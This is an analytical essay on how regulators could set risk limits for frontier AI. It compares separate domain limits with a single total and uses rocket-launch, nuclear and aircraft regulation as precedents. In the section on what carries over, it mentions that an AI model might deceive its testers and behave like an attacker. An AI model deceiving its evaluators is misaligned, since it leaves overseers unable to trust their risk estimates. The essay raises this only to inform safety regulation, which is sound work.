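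It is also unclear whose acts should count toward a limit on total risk. If every jury's verdicts count, each conviction uses up some of the allowed risk, and the standard of proof has to keep rising. If jurors count only their own verdicts, the verdict may depend on which trials they heard before. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person should be allowed to take a risk that another is not, merely because the other has used up a lifetime "moral risk budget".

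These objections are weaker for AI. Defendants can demand the same standard of proof as everyone else because their guilt doesn't depend on other people's trials. A developer has no comparable right to expose the public to danger, and its model adds to the danger from other models. Under a 1% limit on the whole industry, a regulator could approve sixteen independent models with a 0.06% risk each, but not a seventeenth. That would be unfair to the last developer if places went to whoever came first, but the regulator could allocate them in advance.

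Even so, judging whole plans removes the contradiction only if the plan has no end. An industry limit of 1% a year allows a risk of nearly 10% over ten years, so a regulator that applied the 1% limit to the whole decade would forbid what it had permitted one year at a time. If a rule has several limits, judging whole plans also means adding up the risks from all domains, since they belong to the same plan.

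### Weighing the risks

Huemer's own solution is to give up the absolute ban. If a bad feature counts against an act with weight W when the act certainly has it, it counts with weight p × W when the act has it with probability p. People can then compare this weight with the good the act would do.

Suppose a model saves 1,000 lives a year through better medicine but has a 0.6% yearly chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is 600 expected deaths a year. Releasing it saves 400 lives a year on average. Releasing two such models saves 800, if their benefits and risks simply add up. Judging the models together therefore gives the same answer as judging each one alone, whether or not the company sells them separately.

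Weighing also gives a reason for the level of risk a regulator allows. In the example, weighing sets the limit at the break-even risk, which is 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the complaint that fixed limits are arbitrary, because nobody can say why the limit is 0.1% and not 0.2%. Tarsney derives a fixed limit from a general principle of rational choice, but in the simplest cases it rules out only acts that are at least 50% likely to be wrong. Tarsney concedes that this looks too lax for serious wrongs, such as punishing the innocent, and adds that other principles could demand more caution.

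However, agencies can't do this weighing separately for each domain. Someone has to add up the harms before comparing them with the benefits. Suppose the model also has a 0.6% chance of enabling a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people. A health agency compares 600 expected deaths with 1,000 lives saved and approves the model, and a cybersecurity agency does the same. Both have counted the same 1,000 lives, so they approve a model that is expected to cause 200 more deaths a year than it prevents.

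Many people will also dislike that, under simple weighing, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to prevent this by capping how much benefits can count. If saving lives can never count for more than 100 points, and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify more than a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. The drawback is that once benefits approach the cap, saving another life adds almost nothing. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks why helping someone should matter less because others have also been helped.

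### Harms without a common scale

The best defence of separate limits is that some harms can't be measured on a common scale. An epidemic kills people, while losing control of AI might leave everyone alive but permanently unable to govern themselves. To put both into one total, a regulator has to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of self-government.

Suppose one AI model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Another has a 0.01% yearly chance of ending self-government. If losing self-government is as bad as a million deaths, the first model is ten times worse, but if it is as bad as a billion deaths, the second is a hundred times worse. A regulator couldn't find out by experiment which figure is right, and people who agree about all the facts could still choose different ones.

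Under separate limits, a reduction in one kind of harm can't offset an increase in another, so no one has to weigh the two against each other. People already think this way in politics. Halving road deaths doesn't entitle a government to cancel an election, and voters can object to the cancellation without saying how many lives an election is worth.

The defence answers part of the case against separate limits. In Jackson and Smith's example, both shots risk the same wrong, so one limit applies to them together. By contrast, a model with a 0.6% risk of causing an epidemic and a 0.6% risk of ending self-government stays within a separate 1% limit on each. The regulator contradicts itself only if it also limits the total risk or set both limits for the same reason. The complaint that a model with more total risk can pass while one with less fails also depends on the risks being ones that can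 be added.

Lee-Stronach shows that a theory can refuse such trades and still give consistent verdicts about risky acts. One version ranks the kinds of harm and uses the lower-ranked kind only to break ties. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith scores each harm with a pair of numbers, such as (−1, 0) for a death and (0, −1) for a headache. The second numbers matter only if the first are equal. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies this kind of ordering to severe environmental harms.

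A ranked system is consistent, but its ranking is extreme. If self-government comes first, a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of losing it outweighs any number of deaths. Separate limits are more moderate because they don't rank the harms and they allow some of each. But this means we can't assume they are consistent just because a ranked system is. The lack of a common scale is a reason not to add up the harms, but it doesn't show that a fixed limit is the right way to control each one.

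Regulators can't entirely avoid comparing dangers, either. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent 50 expected deaths a year from epidemics, and the other would reduce the yearly chance of losing self-government by 0.001 percentage points. If the regulator tightens the biological limit so that the developer chooses the first, it acts as though losing self-government is less bad than five million deaths. The regulator can reply that one decision doesn't commit it to that exchange rate everywhere, but it has still put one danger ahead of the other in this case.

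### Two dangers that both end in deaths

The defence is much weaker when the harms are the same. Suppose a regulator allows at most 100 expected deaths a year from pathogens and 100 from cyberattacks, and a model is expected to cause 90 of each. The developer could move some of its safety staff from cyberattacks to pathogens, which would reduce expected deaths from pathogens to 20 but raise those from cyberattacks to 110. The total would fall from 180 to 130. Separate limits forbid this change, so on average 50 more people would die each year, and the regulator can't say that the deaths are impossible to compare.

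The regulator might have other reasons to forbid the change. If cyberattacks mostly killed hospital patients, the patients could object to bearing more risk so that others could bear less. But if both dangers threatened everyone equally, each person's risk would fall, and nobody would have the kind of objection that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch describe. The regulator might also trust the cyber estimate more and doubt that the biological risk had really fallen. That is a good reason to demand better evidence, but not to forbid the change if the evidence is good.

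This defence supports dividing dangers by the kind of harm, but AI rules mostly divide them by cause. They treat pathogens and cyberattacks as separate domains although both can kill, and loss of control as one domain although it could lead to mass death, the loss of self-government or both. Automated AI research, another domain, isn't itself a harm. A regulator that relied on this defence would count deaths from all domains together and set a separate limit for the loss of self-government.

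### One limit or several

Lee-Stronach proves that the skier problem affects every fixed limit on an act's own risk. No such limit can always give a verdict, permit some risky acts, forbid others that aren't certain to do wrong, and also give the same answer however one describes the acts. The proof covers limits on expected harm as well as probability. If two models are each expected to cause 60 deaths, each passes a limit of 100, but together they exceed it.

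Fixed limits also fail when every option exceeds them. Suppose hospitals depend on an old model with a 3% yearly risk, and the only replacement has a 2% risk. Both are over a 1% limit, so the limit gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

Using several limits creates a different problem, because splitting a domain can change the verdict. Martin Smith gives the example of a rule that lets people ignore any outcome less likely than one in five million. Someone wants to give a friend a headache pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. The chance of poisoning the friend is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and the rule lets the person ignore them all.

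Grouping equally bad outcomes together doesn't solve this. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten, no two outcomes are equally bad, so the rule still excludes them all even though more lives are at stake. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is worse, because each harmless pill then also falls below the limit and nothing is left to base a decision on.

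Smith suggests deciding which risks to ignore by how much explanation they would need if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Picking a poisoned pill at random would need none, even if that outcome were divided into many less likely ones. On this measure, if a catastrophe in each domain would need an extraordinary explanation, so would a catastrophe in at least one of them, and a regulator could judge the domains one by one without contradiction. But the measure doesn't distinguish between one poisoned pill in ten and one in ten million, so Smith still uses probabilities to weigh the risks that can't be ignored.

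We can separate the two faults by replacing several limits with a single limit on each model's total risk and seeing what changes. The table assumes that the risks are independent and that every harm is a death.

| Case | Separate 1% limits | One 1% limit on each model's total |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a 0.6% risk in each of two domains | Passes | Fails, at about 1.2% |
| A regulator splits one domain with a 1.2% risk into two with 0.6% each | Fails before the split, passes after | Fails before and after |
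| Two models, each with a 0.6% risk in the same domain | Both pass | Both pass |
| A model with a 2% risk would replace one with 3% | Fails | Fails |

Using a single limit changes the results in the top two rows, so those faults come from having several limits. They are faults only because the harms are measured on the same scale. The results in the bottom two rows stay the same, because those faults come from using any fixed limit. A regulator could avoid them only by weighing risks and benefits together, which again requires probabilities and a common scale.

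## What happened when other regulators faced the same choice?

American regulators of rocket launches, nuclear reactors and aircraft have all had to decide whether to limit each danger separately or limit the total. The rocket case is closest to the AI debate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, adopted a limit on total risk after first rejecting one for much the same reasons that people now give for separate AI thresholds.

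### Rocket launches: why the regulator chose three limits

A failed rocket can hurt people on the ground mainly through debris, toxic gas from its propellant, and blast waves that break distant windows. The FAA measures all three by *expected casualties*, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure. In its 2000 proposal, the FAA counted an injury as serious if, for example, it kept someone in hospital for more than 48 hours. A limit of 30 per million means that a million repeats of the same launch would, on average, kill or seriously injure no more than 30 members of the public.

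The FAA took its limit of 30 per million from the US Air Force in 1999 and at first applied it only to debris. In 2000 it proposed applying the same limit to debris, toxic gas and blast combined. Launch companies objected that this would delay launches and raise costs, because they expected debris alone to reach or come close to the limit on routes over Africa or Europe.

A working group of FAA and Air Force officials then reconsidered. As the FAA explained in 2002, the group agreed that calculating the total risk of each launch would be "an ideal approach", but it recommended a separate limit for each hazard.

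One problem was that analysts made a different cautious assumption for each hazard. When they didn't know where people would be, they assumed for blast that everyone was indoors, where flying glass could hit them. For toxic gas, they assumed that at least some people were outdoors. Each assumption is sensible alone, but adding the results counts some people as both indoors and outdoors. The Air Force's eastern range accepted toxic risks estimated at up to 233 per million, nearly eight times its limit for debris, but the estimate left out several factors that could lower the toxic risk.

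The injuries were also hard to compare. Debris crushes or pierces the body, while toxic gas damages the lungs, skin and eyes. A person's age affects the harm from gas much more than the harm from flying glass, and an expected casualty from debris is more likely to be a death. Even for debris alone, the FAA struggled to define a dangerous impact. It noted in 2000 that a tackled football player usually absorbs 400 to 500 foot-pounds of energy unhurt, while a bullet carrying 120 foot-pounds may kill.

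The working group considered a higher limit on total risk, which might have satisfied the companies, but said a new figure would be hard to justify without historical data. This was an objection to choosing a new number, not to adding the hazards together. The old number also had a weak justification. When Boeing complained that 30 per million lacked a mathematical basis, the FAA replied in its 2006 rule that the figure was current practice and had been required since 1999.

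The officials also considered limiting both the total and each hazard, but saw no significant benefit in doing so. In 2006 the FAA gave each hazard its own limit of 30 per million.

They didn't expect this to make much difference. One hazard usually accounted for most of a launch's risk, and conditions that made one hazard worse tended to make another milder, so they thought most totals would stay near 30. A 2001 study had found that only a few commercial launches in the previous five years would have failed a combined limit of 30. AI regulators can't rely on this pattern, because general improvements in a model tend to raise the risk in several domains at once.

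### What had changed by 2016

| Year | Limit on expected casualties per million launches | Highest total allowed for the three hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 30 for debris | No limit |
| 2000 (proposed) | 30 for all three together | 30 |
| 2006 | 30 for each | 90 |
| 2016 | 100 for all three together, after rounding | Just under 150 |

After more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, the Air Force replaced it in 2010 with a limit of 100 per million for the three hazards together. NASA did the same after about 129 launches. Meanwhile, the FAA's separate limits had begun to block flights that the government wanted. By 2014, when the FAA proposed changing the rule, it had needed to waive its limits for every commercial mission to the International Space Station.

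The FAA was already using a total to decide some of these waivers. In 2013, an Orbital Sciences launch exceeded the separate limit for blast, but the FAA let it go ahead because the combined risk from all three hazards stayed below the Air Force's limit of 100 per million.

In its 2014 proposal, the FAA also pointed out that separate limits could stop one rocket and allow a more dangerous one. A rocket with a risk of 30 per million from each hazard could fly, but one with a risk of 31 per million from debris and none from other hazards could not. Separate limits for AI models would have the same fault. The FAA argued that a limit on risk to the whole public should depend on how many people a launch might seriously injure, regardless of the cause.

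It then answered its own earlier objections. Analysts could add the injuries because they counted only those at level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which emergency doctors use to rank injuries from minor (1) to unsurvivable (6). They could use realistic locations for people to avoid assuming that anyone was in two places at once. Even with the cautious assumptions, the error would usually be small because one hazard made up most of the risk. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the estimates were 98 to 121 per million for debris, less than 10 for toxic gas and almost zero for blast.

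Little of this was new. The FAA cited its own 2002 notice to explain how analysts count casualties, and its officials already knew in 2002 that one hazard usually dominates. The main change was that two experienced agencies had since accepted a higher number.

The 5,000 launches are weaker evidence about risk than they seem. If each had posed a risk of 30 per million from one hazard, that hazard would have caused an average of 0.15 casualties over the whole series, with at least an 85% chance of none. Even 5,000 launches without a casualty can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of harmful accidents above about 600 per million, twenty times the limit. The FAA also cited more than 100 government flights that hurt no one on the ground despite predicted risks above 100 per million. This is also weak evidence, because a hundred flights at 300 per million each would cause only 0.03 casualties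 on average.

Critics raised this problem before the FAA adopted the final rule, *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, called the success of a few flights under waivers statistically irrelevant. The FAA replied that it wasn't relying on those flights. By law it could regulate only as far as safety required, and the Air Force and NASA had both concluded that the data didn't justify a stricter limit. In 2014, however, the FAA had said that government launches gave it the historical data it needed. Those launches actually supplied a precedent, a level of risk that other agencies had been willing to accept. AI regulators have neither a long record nor another agency's established limit to copy.

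In 2016 no company opposed adding the hazards together. A single limit would have been stricter than three separate ones in 2000, but in 2016 it was looser. Any rocket that met three limits of 30 had a total of at most 90, so it also met the new limit, and the FAA expected the change to save $8.3 million to $16.7 million by reducing waivers. The companies seem to have objected in 2000 mainly to how low the limit was. AI developers might likewise accept a high limit on total risk but object to a low one by saying the total is impossible to calculate, even if the calculation is the same.

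### What rounding allowed

The FAA wrote the new limit as 1 × 10⁻⁴ and told companies to round their results to one significant figure, as the limit itself was. A total of 149 per million would round down to 100 and pass, but 151 would round up to 200 and fail. The working limit was therefore about 150 per million, 50% higher than the Air Force's. ACTA objected that this difference was "real and significant".

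The FAA answered that nobody could estimate launch risk precisely enough to tell 100 per million from 149 per million. Expected casualties rise in proportion to the chance that the rocket fails, and analysts often disagree about that chance. The Delta II had failed in nine of 227 launches before one NASA mission, yet accepted methods gave estimates of its chance of failure on that mission ranging from below 2% to above 4%. The same launch could have an estimated risk of 70 per million under one method and 140 per million under another. The uncertainty is greater for new rockets. After two successful flights, one approved method gives a failure probability of 28%, with about a 20% chance that the true probability is at least twice as high.

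This is a good reason to distrust the second digit of an estimate, but it doesn't explain why the rounding should favour the company. The boundary is still sharp, but rounding moves it from 100 to 150 per million. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would have put the boundary at 95 per million after rounding. The FAA rejected this because it would imply too much precision, although 9 × 10⁻⁵ also has only one significant figure.

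If AI estimates were rounded on the same principle, a regulator could at best compare their orders of magnitude. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster differ eightfold on the probability of extinction by 2100, so even the first digit of an estimate means little.

### Why the same rule separated launch from reentry

The FAA combined the three hazards but set separate limits for launch and reentry. Its older rules for spacecraft that return to Earth had allowed a debris risk of 30 per million for both phases together. The agency had refused to set a limit for each phase because two limits of 30 would have allowed a total of 60. In 2016 it gave each phase its own limit of 100 per million for all hazards combined, so with rounding a mission could now pose a total risk of almost 300 per million.

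The FAA's main argument was that reentry involves a new decision. Once a capsule is in orbit, the operator checks its condition before deciding whether to bring it down. By then nobody can make the launch safer, so it makes little sense for the launch's risk to determine how much risk the reentry may pose. One company may launch a capsule that another brings back, and the two phases usually endanger different people. The old rule also meant that a rocket could use its full risk allowance if it carried a satellite, but not if it carried a capsule that would return.

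The FAA kept one limit for suborbital flights, which go up and come down without entering orbit. XCOR Aerospace, which planned such flights, noted that reentry follows launch within about four minutes and that nobody can prevent it. In 2002 the working group had also refused to separate the risk near the launch site from the risk farther along the route, because doing so would hide the risk of the whole flight.

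These choices are consistent if a regulator adds up all the risks that follow from one decision and starts a new total when someone makes another decision with new information. Releasing an AI model for anyone to download resembles a suborbital flight because the developer can't stop what follows. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop and check it before offering it to more customers or connecting it to new tools, so a separate assessment at each stage would be reasonable. But each stage could still affect every domain and may expose the same people each time, which is less often true of launch and reentry.

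Splitting the mission also left one danger out of both limits. ACTA pointed out that if a capsule fails its health check, it may stay in orbit until it falls to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed that it didn't count this risk, because the law let it license only deliberate reentries.

### The separate limits that remain

Some separate limits remain alongside the total. *Safety criteria*, in the government's online collection of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the rule in force in August 2026. The rule still limits expected casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast combined to 1 in 10,000. It also limits the chance that a launch will kill or seriously injure any one person outside the launch operation to one in a million, with a looser limit for workers at neighbouring sites. Aircraft and important assets, such as national security satellites awaiting launch, have their own limits.

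Most of these limits divide risk by who or what is exposed, not by what causes the harm. They guard against unfairness that a limit on total risk can allow. If a launch had a total risk of 50 per million and all of it fell equally on one family of five, each person would face a risk of 10 per million. The launch would meet the limit on total risk, but each person's risk would be ten times the individual limit.

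Another rule covers unlikely but large disasters. One way to comply is to show that if the vehicle failed during any significant part of the flight, it would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average. This calculation ignores how likely the failure is. Suppose a rocket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing over a city, and a failure there would cause 0.05 casualties on average. Its total risk is 50 casualties per million flights, which is within the limit for total risk. But 0.05 is fifty times the limit for a single failure, so the operator must have a system that can abort the flight, or prove that the rocket is reliable enough to do without one.

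This works rather like a capability threshold, because it depends on how much harm the system could do, not how likely that harm is. But the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), from a group of industry and government representatives, says that reentry operators can't realistically meet the requirement and have to ask for waivers. They can't blow up a capsule with people inside, and blowing up any capsule would scatter the debris that the rule is meant to prevent. FAA guidance suggests proving reliability with about 87,000 flights without a failure, but the agency had licensed only about 900 launches and 54 reentries.

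Companies on the committee would benefit from a looser rule, but the problem is real. A rule that ignores probability can block a system that is very unlikely to fail, but giving credit for reliability may require evidence that would take centuries to collect. AI developers would face a similar choice if a regulator let them release a model above a capability threshold once they had proved that misuse was very rare.

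The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee also complained that the FAA had begun to count the risk to ships far from the launch site without raising the limit on total risk. Some launches that the agency had approved under older rules might now exceed that limit. With separate limits, each new danger gets its own allowance, so the total allowed risk rises. A single total is therefore better at keeping risk down as regulators learn about new dangers, but it also gives companies a reason to resist counting them.

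A risk limit on each launch, like aviation's limits per flight-hour, lets the industry's total risk grow with the number of launches. As an alternative, the FAA suggested to the committee that the whole industry could share a yearly risk budget in keeping with the industry's value to the country, and that larger rockets might be allowed more risk. Some members liked parts of this proposal, but the committee didn't agree on any approach.

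### Nuclear reactors: a total that the regulator withdrew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to estimate total risk much earlier. In 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), prepared by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team studied two reactors in detail. It listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and traced the paths that could follow, depending on whether each safety system worked or failed. It then estimated the probability of each failure from the records of parts such as pumps and valves, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and added the results.

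The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The study's summary estimated that a hundred reactors together had about a one-in-a-million chance of killing at least 1,000 people in a year, about the same as meteorites.

The Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 review, the group called the general method an important advance. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they concluded the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They also said the summary described the full study poorly and had encouraged people to misuse it.

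One weakness of the study was how it treated failures with a shared cause. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in a million, but if the same flood always disables both, they will fail together one time in a thousand. When it was unclear how closely such failures were linked, the study sometimes used the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is about one in 32,000. This was a convenient compromise, but nothing about how pumps fail makes that figure likely to be correct.

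In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the summary of the Reactor Safety Study and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident revived interest in the study's method. The study was useful for comparing the ways a reactor could fail, even though its estimate of overall risk was too uncertain to reassure the public.

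The Commission returned to overall risk in its safety goals of 1986. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans then had about a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed a reactor accident to add about one in two million. A similar goal covered deaths from cancer. Both goals cover the combined risk from all types of reactor accident, but a plant doesn't automatically lose its licence if its estimated risk exceeds them.

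Deaths are hard to estimate because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the reactor. The Commission and its staff therefore came to use subsidiary limits on two events that come before any deaths. Serious core damage should happen at most once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation at most once in 100,000. If such a release gave a person living nearby a 3% chance of sudden death, one release in 100,000 years would add a yearly risk of three in ten million, within the goal of five in ten million.

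An outsider can check whether the nuclear limits are strict enough by asking whether a release would kill only 3% of the people nearby. Companies haven't linked their AI capability thresholds to a stated goal, so nobody can check them in this way.

### Aircraft: a separate limit made from a total

Aircraft designers have to meet a separate limit for each failure. Any failure condition that would prevent a large airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur less than about once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators reached this figure partly by guesswork, though people in AI policy often cite it as an example of a precise safety standard. European certification guidance explains the calculation.

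Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so all such failures together should cause at most one serious accident in ten million flight-hours. But no one could check this total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, so that each could occur at most once in a billion flight-hours.

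The guidance describes the number one hundred as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each at its limit, they could together cause three accidents in ten million hours, three times the original target. The division still lets brake engineers work without waiting for autopilot engineers, and this independence is also the main practical attraction of separate AI triggers. The aircraft limits have the advantage that anyone can trace them back to a total and see which assumption to question.

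No manufacturer can test a part for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers combine the failure rates of parts they can test. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the systems are independent, so designers keep them physically apart and must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

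### What carries over to AI

Experts on AI, aviation and nuclear power discussed such comparisons at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (which has the same title as the paper by Koessler and co-authors), some thought frontier AI was too new and had too many uses for its risk to be easy to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

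The history supports this reply only in part. The Reactor Safety Study had no record of large reactor accidents to draw on, but it had records for pumps, valves and pipes. AI testers can measure how often a safeguard fails against known attacks, but they can't assume it will fail equally often against new ones or in the next model. Novelty also mattered in the nuclear case, where the Commission lost confidence in its first total within four years and took another seven to set its goals.

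Rocket analysts could also add their hazards more easily because debris, toxic gas and blast usually begin with the same event, the failure of the rocket. The chance of that failure is typically the largest uncertainty, and it affects all three estimates in the same proportion. AI domains have no such shared event, so a poor estimate in one domain can make the total too uncertain to use. Suppose analysts are confident that a model's cyber risk is about 0.1% a year, but think its risk of loss of control could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%. The total is then between about 0.1% and 1.1%. If the limit is 0.5%, the regulator can't tell whether the model passes, even with a precise cyber estimate.

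The experts also warned against applying the same standard to every AI domain when the evidence differs, as it does between cybercrime and autonomous AI. That difference is a good reason to ask for different kinds of evidence in each domain, but the launch rules show that regulators need not accept different amounts of harm. Under those rules, analysts calculate the risks from debris, gas and blast with different models, then add the results.

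The largest difference is that these older limits mostly concern accidents. The 1986 nuclear goals leave out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the Commission said it had no basis for measuring those risks. Many of the dangers AI rules cover, including biological weapons and most cyberattacks, come from people who look for weak points and change their methods when one fails. Loss of control is closer to an accident because no outsider has to intend it, but it has the fewest records of any domain, and a model that deceives its testers could behave more like an attacker than a faulty part.

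## Can domain triggers be tied to a total?

Aircraft regulators set a limit on all catastrophic system failures combined, then divided it into limits engineers could apply one at a time. AI regulators could try something similar. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose the first half of such a scheme. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and make most of its decisions by testing for those capabilities.

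### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The process starts with a risk threshold. Before choosing its level, someone has to decide which harms count, where, and over what period. A 12-month period would fit a company's yearly planning but might miss a biological weapon, which can take several years to develop. American nuclear regulators look at people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society, but for AI the area may have to be the whole world.

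Most regulators seem to have chosen a level by copying other industries or countries. Shipping regulators instead worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and co-authors doubt that revenue would be a good measure for AI, because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

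The company then builds risk models that show how a capability could lead to harm. The models should ideally cover every route to harm, but the proposal allows companies to begin with a few important ones. Finally, the company uses the models to find which capabilities would push the risk past the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

Suppose, for example, that a developer may pose at most a 0.04% yearly risk of a biological catastrophe. Its analysts estimate a risk of 0.01% for a model that scores 40 on a test of laboratory skills, and they expect the risk to quadruple with every additional 20 points. They also expect the developer's safeguards to cut this risk by 90%.

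| Test score | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 80 | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 0.064% |

The developer would need safeguards for any model that scores above 60, and it couldn't release a model that scores above about 93 even with them. Once these thresholds are set, testers only have to measure the score. But the thresholds depend heavily on the risk estimates. If the true risk were ten times higher at every score, the developer would need safeguards above a score of about 27 and shouldn't release any model that scores above 60, even with safeguards.

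### How firmly the limit should bind

One argument for this approach is that setting the same limit for every domain lets regulators treat equal risks equally. Koessler and co-authors concede that a company could also do this without a limit, by estimating its risks and spending its safety budget accordingly. But a limit commits the company to an acceptable level of risk before it tests a model, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The limit also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so developers can adopt a better method without waiting for a new rule.

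The main argument against a total risk limit is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Another is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to be held responsible for every consequence. The three researchers reply that regulators can restrict the limit to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and that no other company is responsible for.

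A limit also gives companies a reason to report low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody estimates the whole risk. This would make it harder for an assessor to aim for a particular total, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the assessors share. If each of five assessors gave a probability 20% too low, multiplying the five together would give a result about two-thirds too low.

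Because of these problems, the proposal says that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that it finds allows too much risk, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it leaves capability thresholds quite loosely tied to risk, since a company can call almost any inconvenient estimate unreliable. Under a firmer option in the proposal, a company that exceeds a risk threshold has to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the decision. The regulator would then at least learn the estimate and why the company rejects it.

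None of this limits the total by itself, because the permitted total still grows with each added domain and developer. To prevent this, the regulator has to choose the total first.

### An invented budget

Suppose a legislature accepts at most a 1% chance a year of an AI catastrophe. The regulator reserves 0.2% for dangers that nobody has listed. It divides the other 0.8% equally among four domains, then divides each domain's 0.2% equally among five developers, so each developer's limit is 0.04% per domain. The twenty limits and the reserve add up to 1%, so the total risk stays within 1% however the dangers are linked, provided that the estimates aren't too low and the reserve is large enough.

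The shares are arbitrary, since nothing about pathogens or cyberattacks makes 0.2% the right figure for both. But any shares that add up to 1% keep the total risk within the limit, so a poor division mainly blocks useful models rather than reducing safety. Letting the shares vary would block fewer of these models, if the regulator trusted the estimates.

Dividing the budget among developers is more awkward. If a sixth developer entered the market, each share would fall to about 0.033%, and a model already at its limit would break the rule without having changed. A company might also set up a subsidiary to claim a second share. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat companies with the same owner as one.

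The budget keeps total risk within a limit and, if the shares are equal, treats equal risks in different domains equally. It can still rank models wrongly, because a model just over one domain's limit can fail while a more dangerous model that stays under every limit passes.

### What 7,500 quiet years would prove

A regulator might hope to check the budget against experience. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. This is because an event with a yearly probability p has a chance of about e^(−np) of not happening in n years, which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

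| Limit to confirm | Yearly risk | Years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | 1% | 300 |
| One domain, all developers | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| One domain, one developer | 0.04% | 7,500 |

Pooling all five developers' experience would reduce the 7,500 years to 1,500 but would test only their average risk. Developers also replace their models so often that the years aren't repeated trials of the same thing.

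A regulator can learn almost nothing from a short record. A developer exactly at its 0.04% limit has a 99.6% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe in that domain, and a developer at ten times the limit still has a 96% chance.

The regulator would therefore have to check the parts of a risk model instead. Suppose one group a year seriously tries to make a pathogen with a developer's model, the safeguards fail 4% of the time, and a group that gets past them succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying these gives the permitted 0.04%. By the rule of three, testers could confirm the 4% if about 75 attempts to defeat the safeguards all failed, and the 1% if about 300 laboratory trials all failed. Intelligence agencies would have to supply the number of groups.

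This is far more practical than waiting 7,500 years, but the answer now depends on the model being right. If the few groups that can defeat the safeguards are also unusually skilled, they might succeed 10% of the time. The risk would then be 0.4%, ten times the limit, even though the developer would have passed both tests with ordinary volunteers.

### How far regulators can rely on risk models

Researchers have tried to supply such models since 2024. SaferAI's cyber models follow *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out six steps for turning test results and expert judgement into risk estimates that a regulator can compare with a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. A network can include both attacks and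 defences, and it can show that a later step is possible only if an earlier one succeeds. However, a standard network can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. It can also become very large, since a yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare both approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and report on a workshop with 22 experts. They include people who developed each approach, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain their doubts.

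Analysts can model only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. This is an especially serious problem for a budget, because a regulator setting a limit needs an upper bound. If the models captured only half of the true risk, five developers that seemed to be at their limits would pose a combined risk of up to 1.6% in the listed domains, which is twice what the budget allows and more than the 0.2% reserve could cover.

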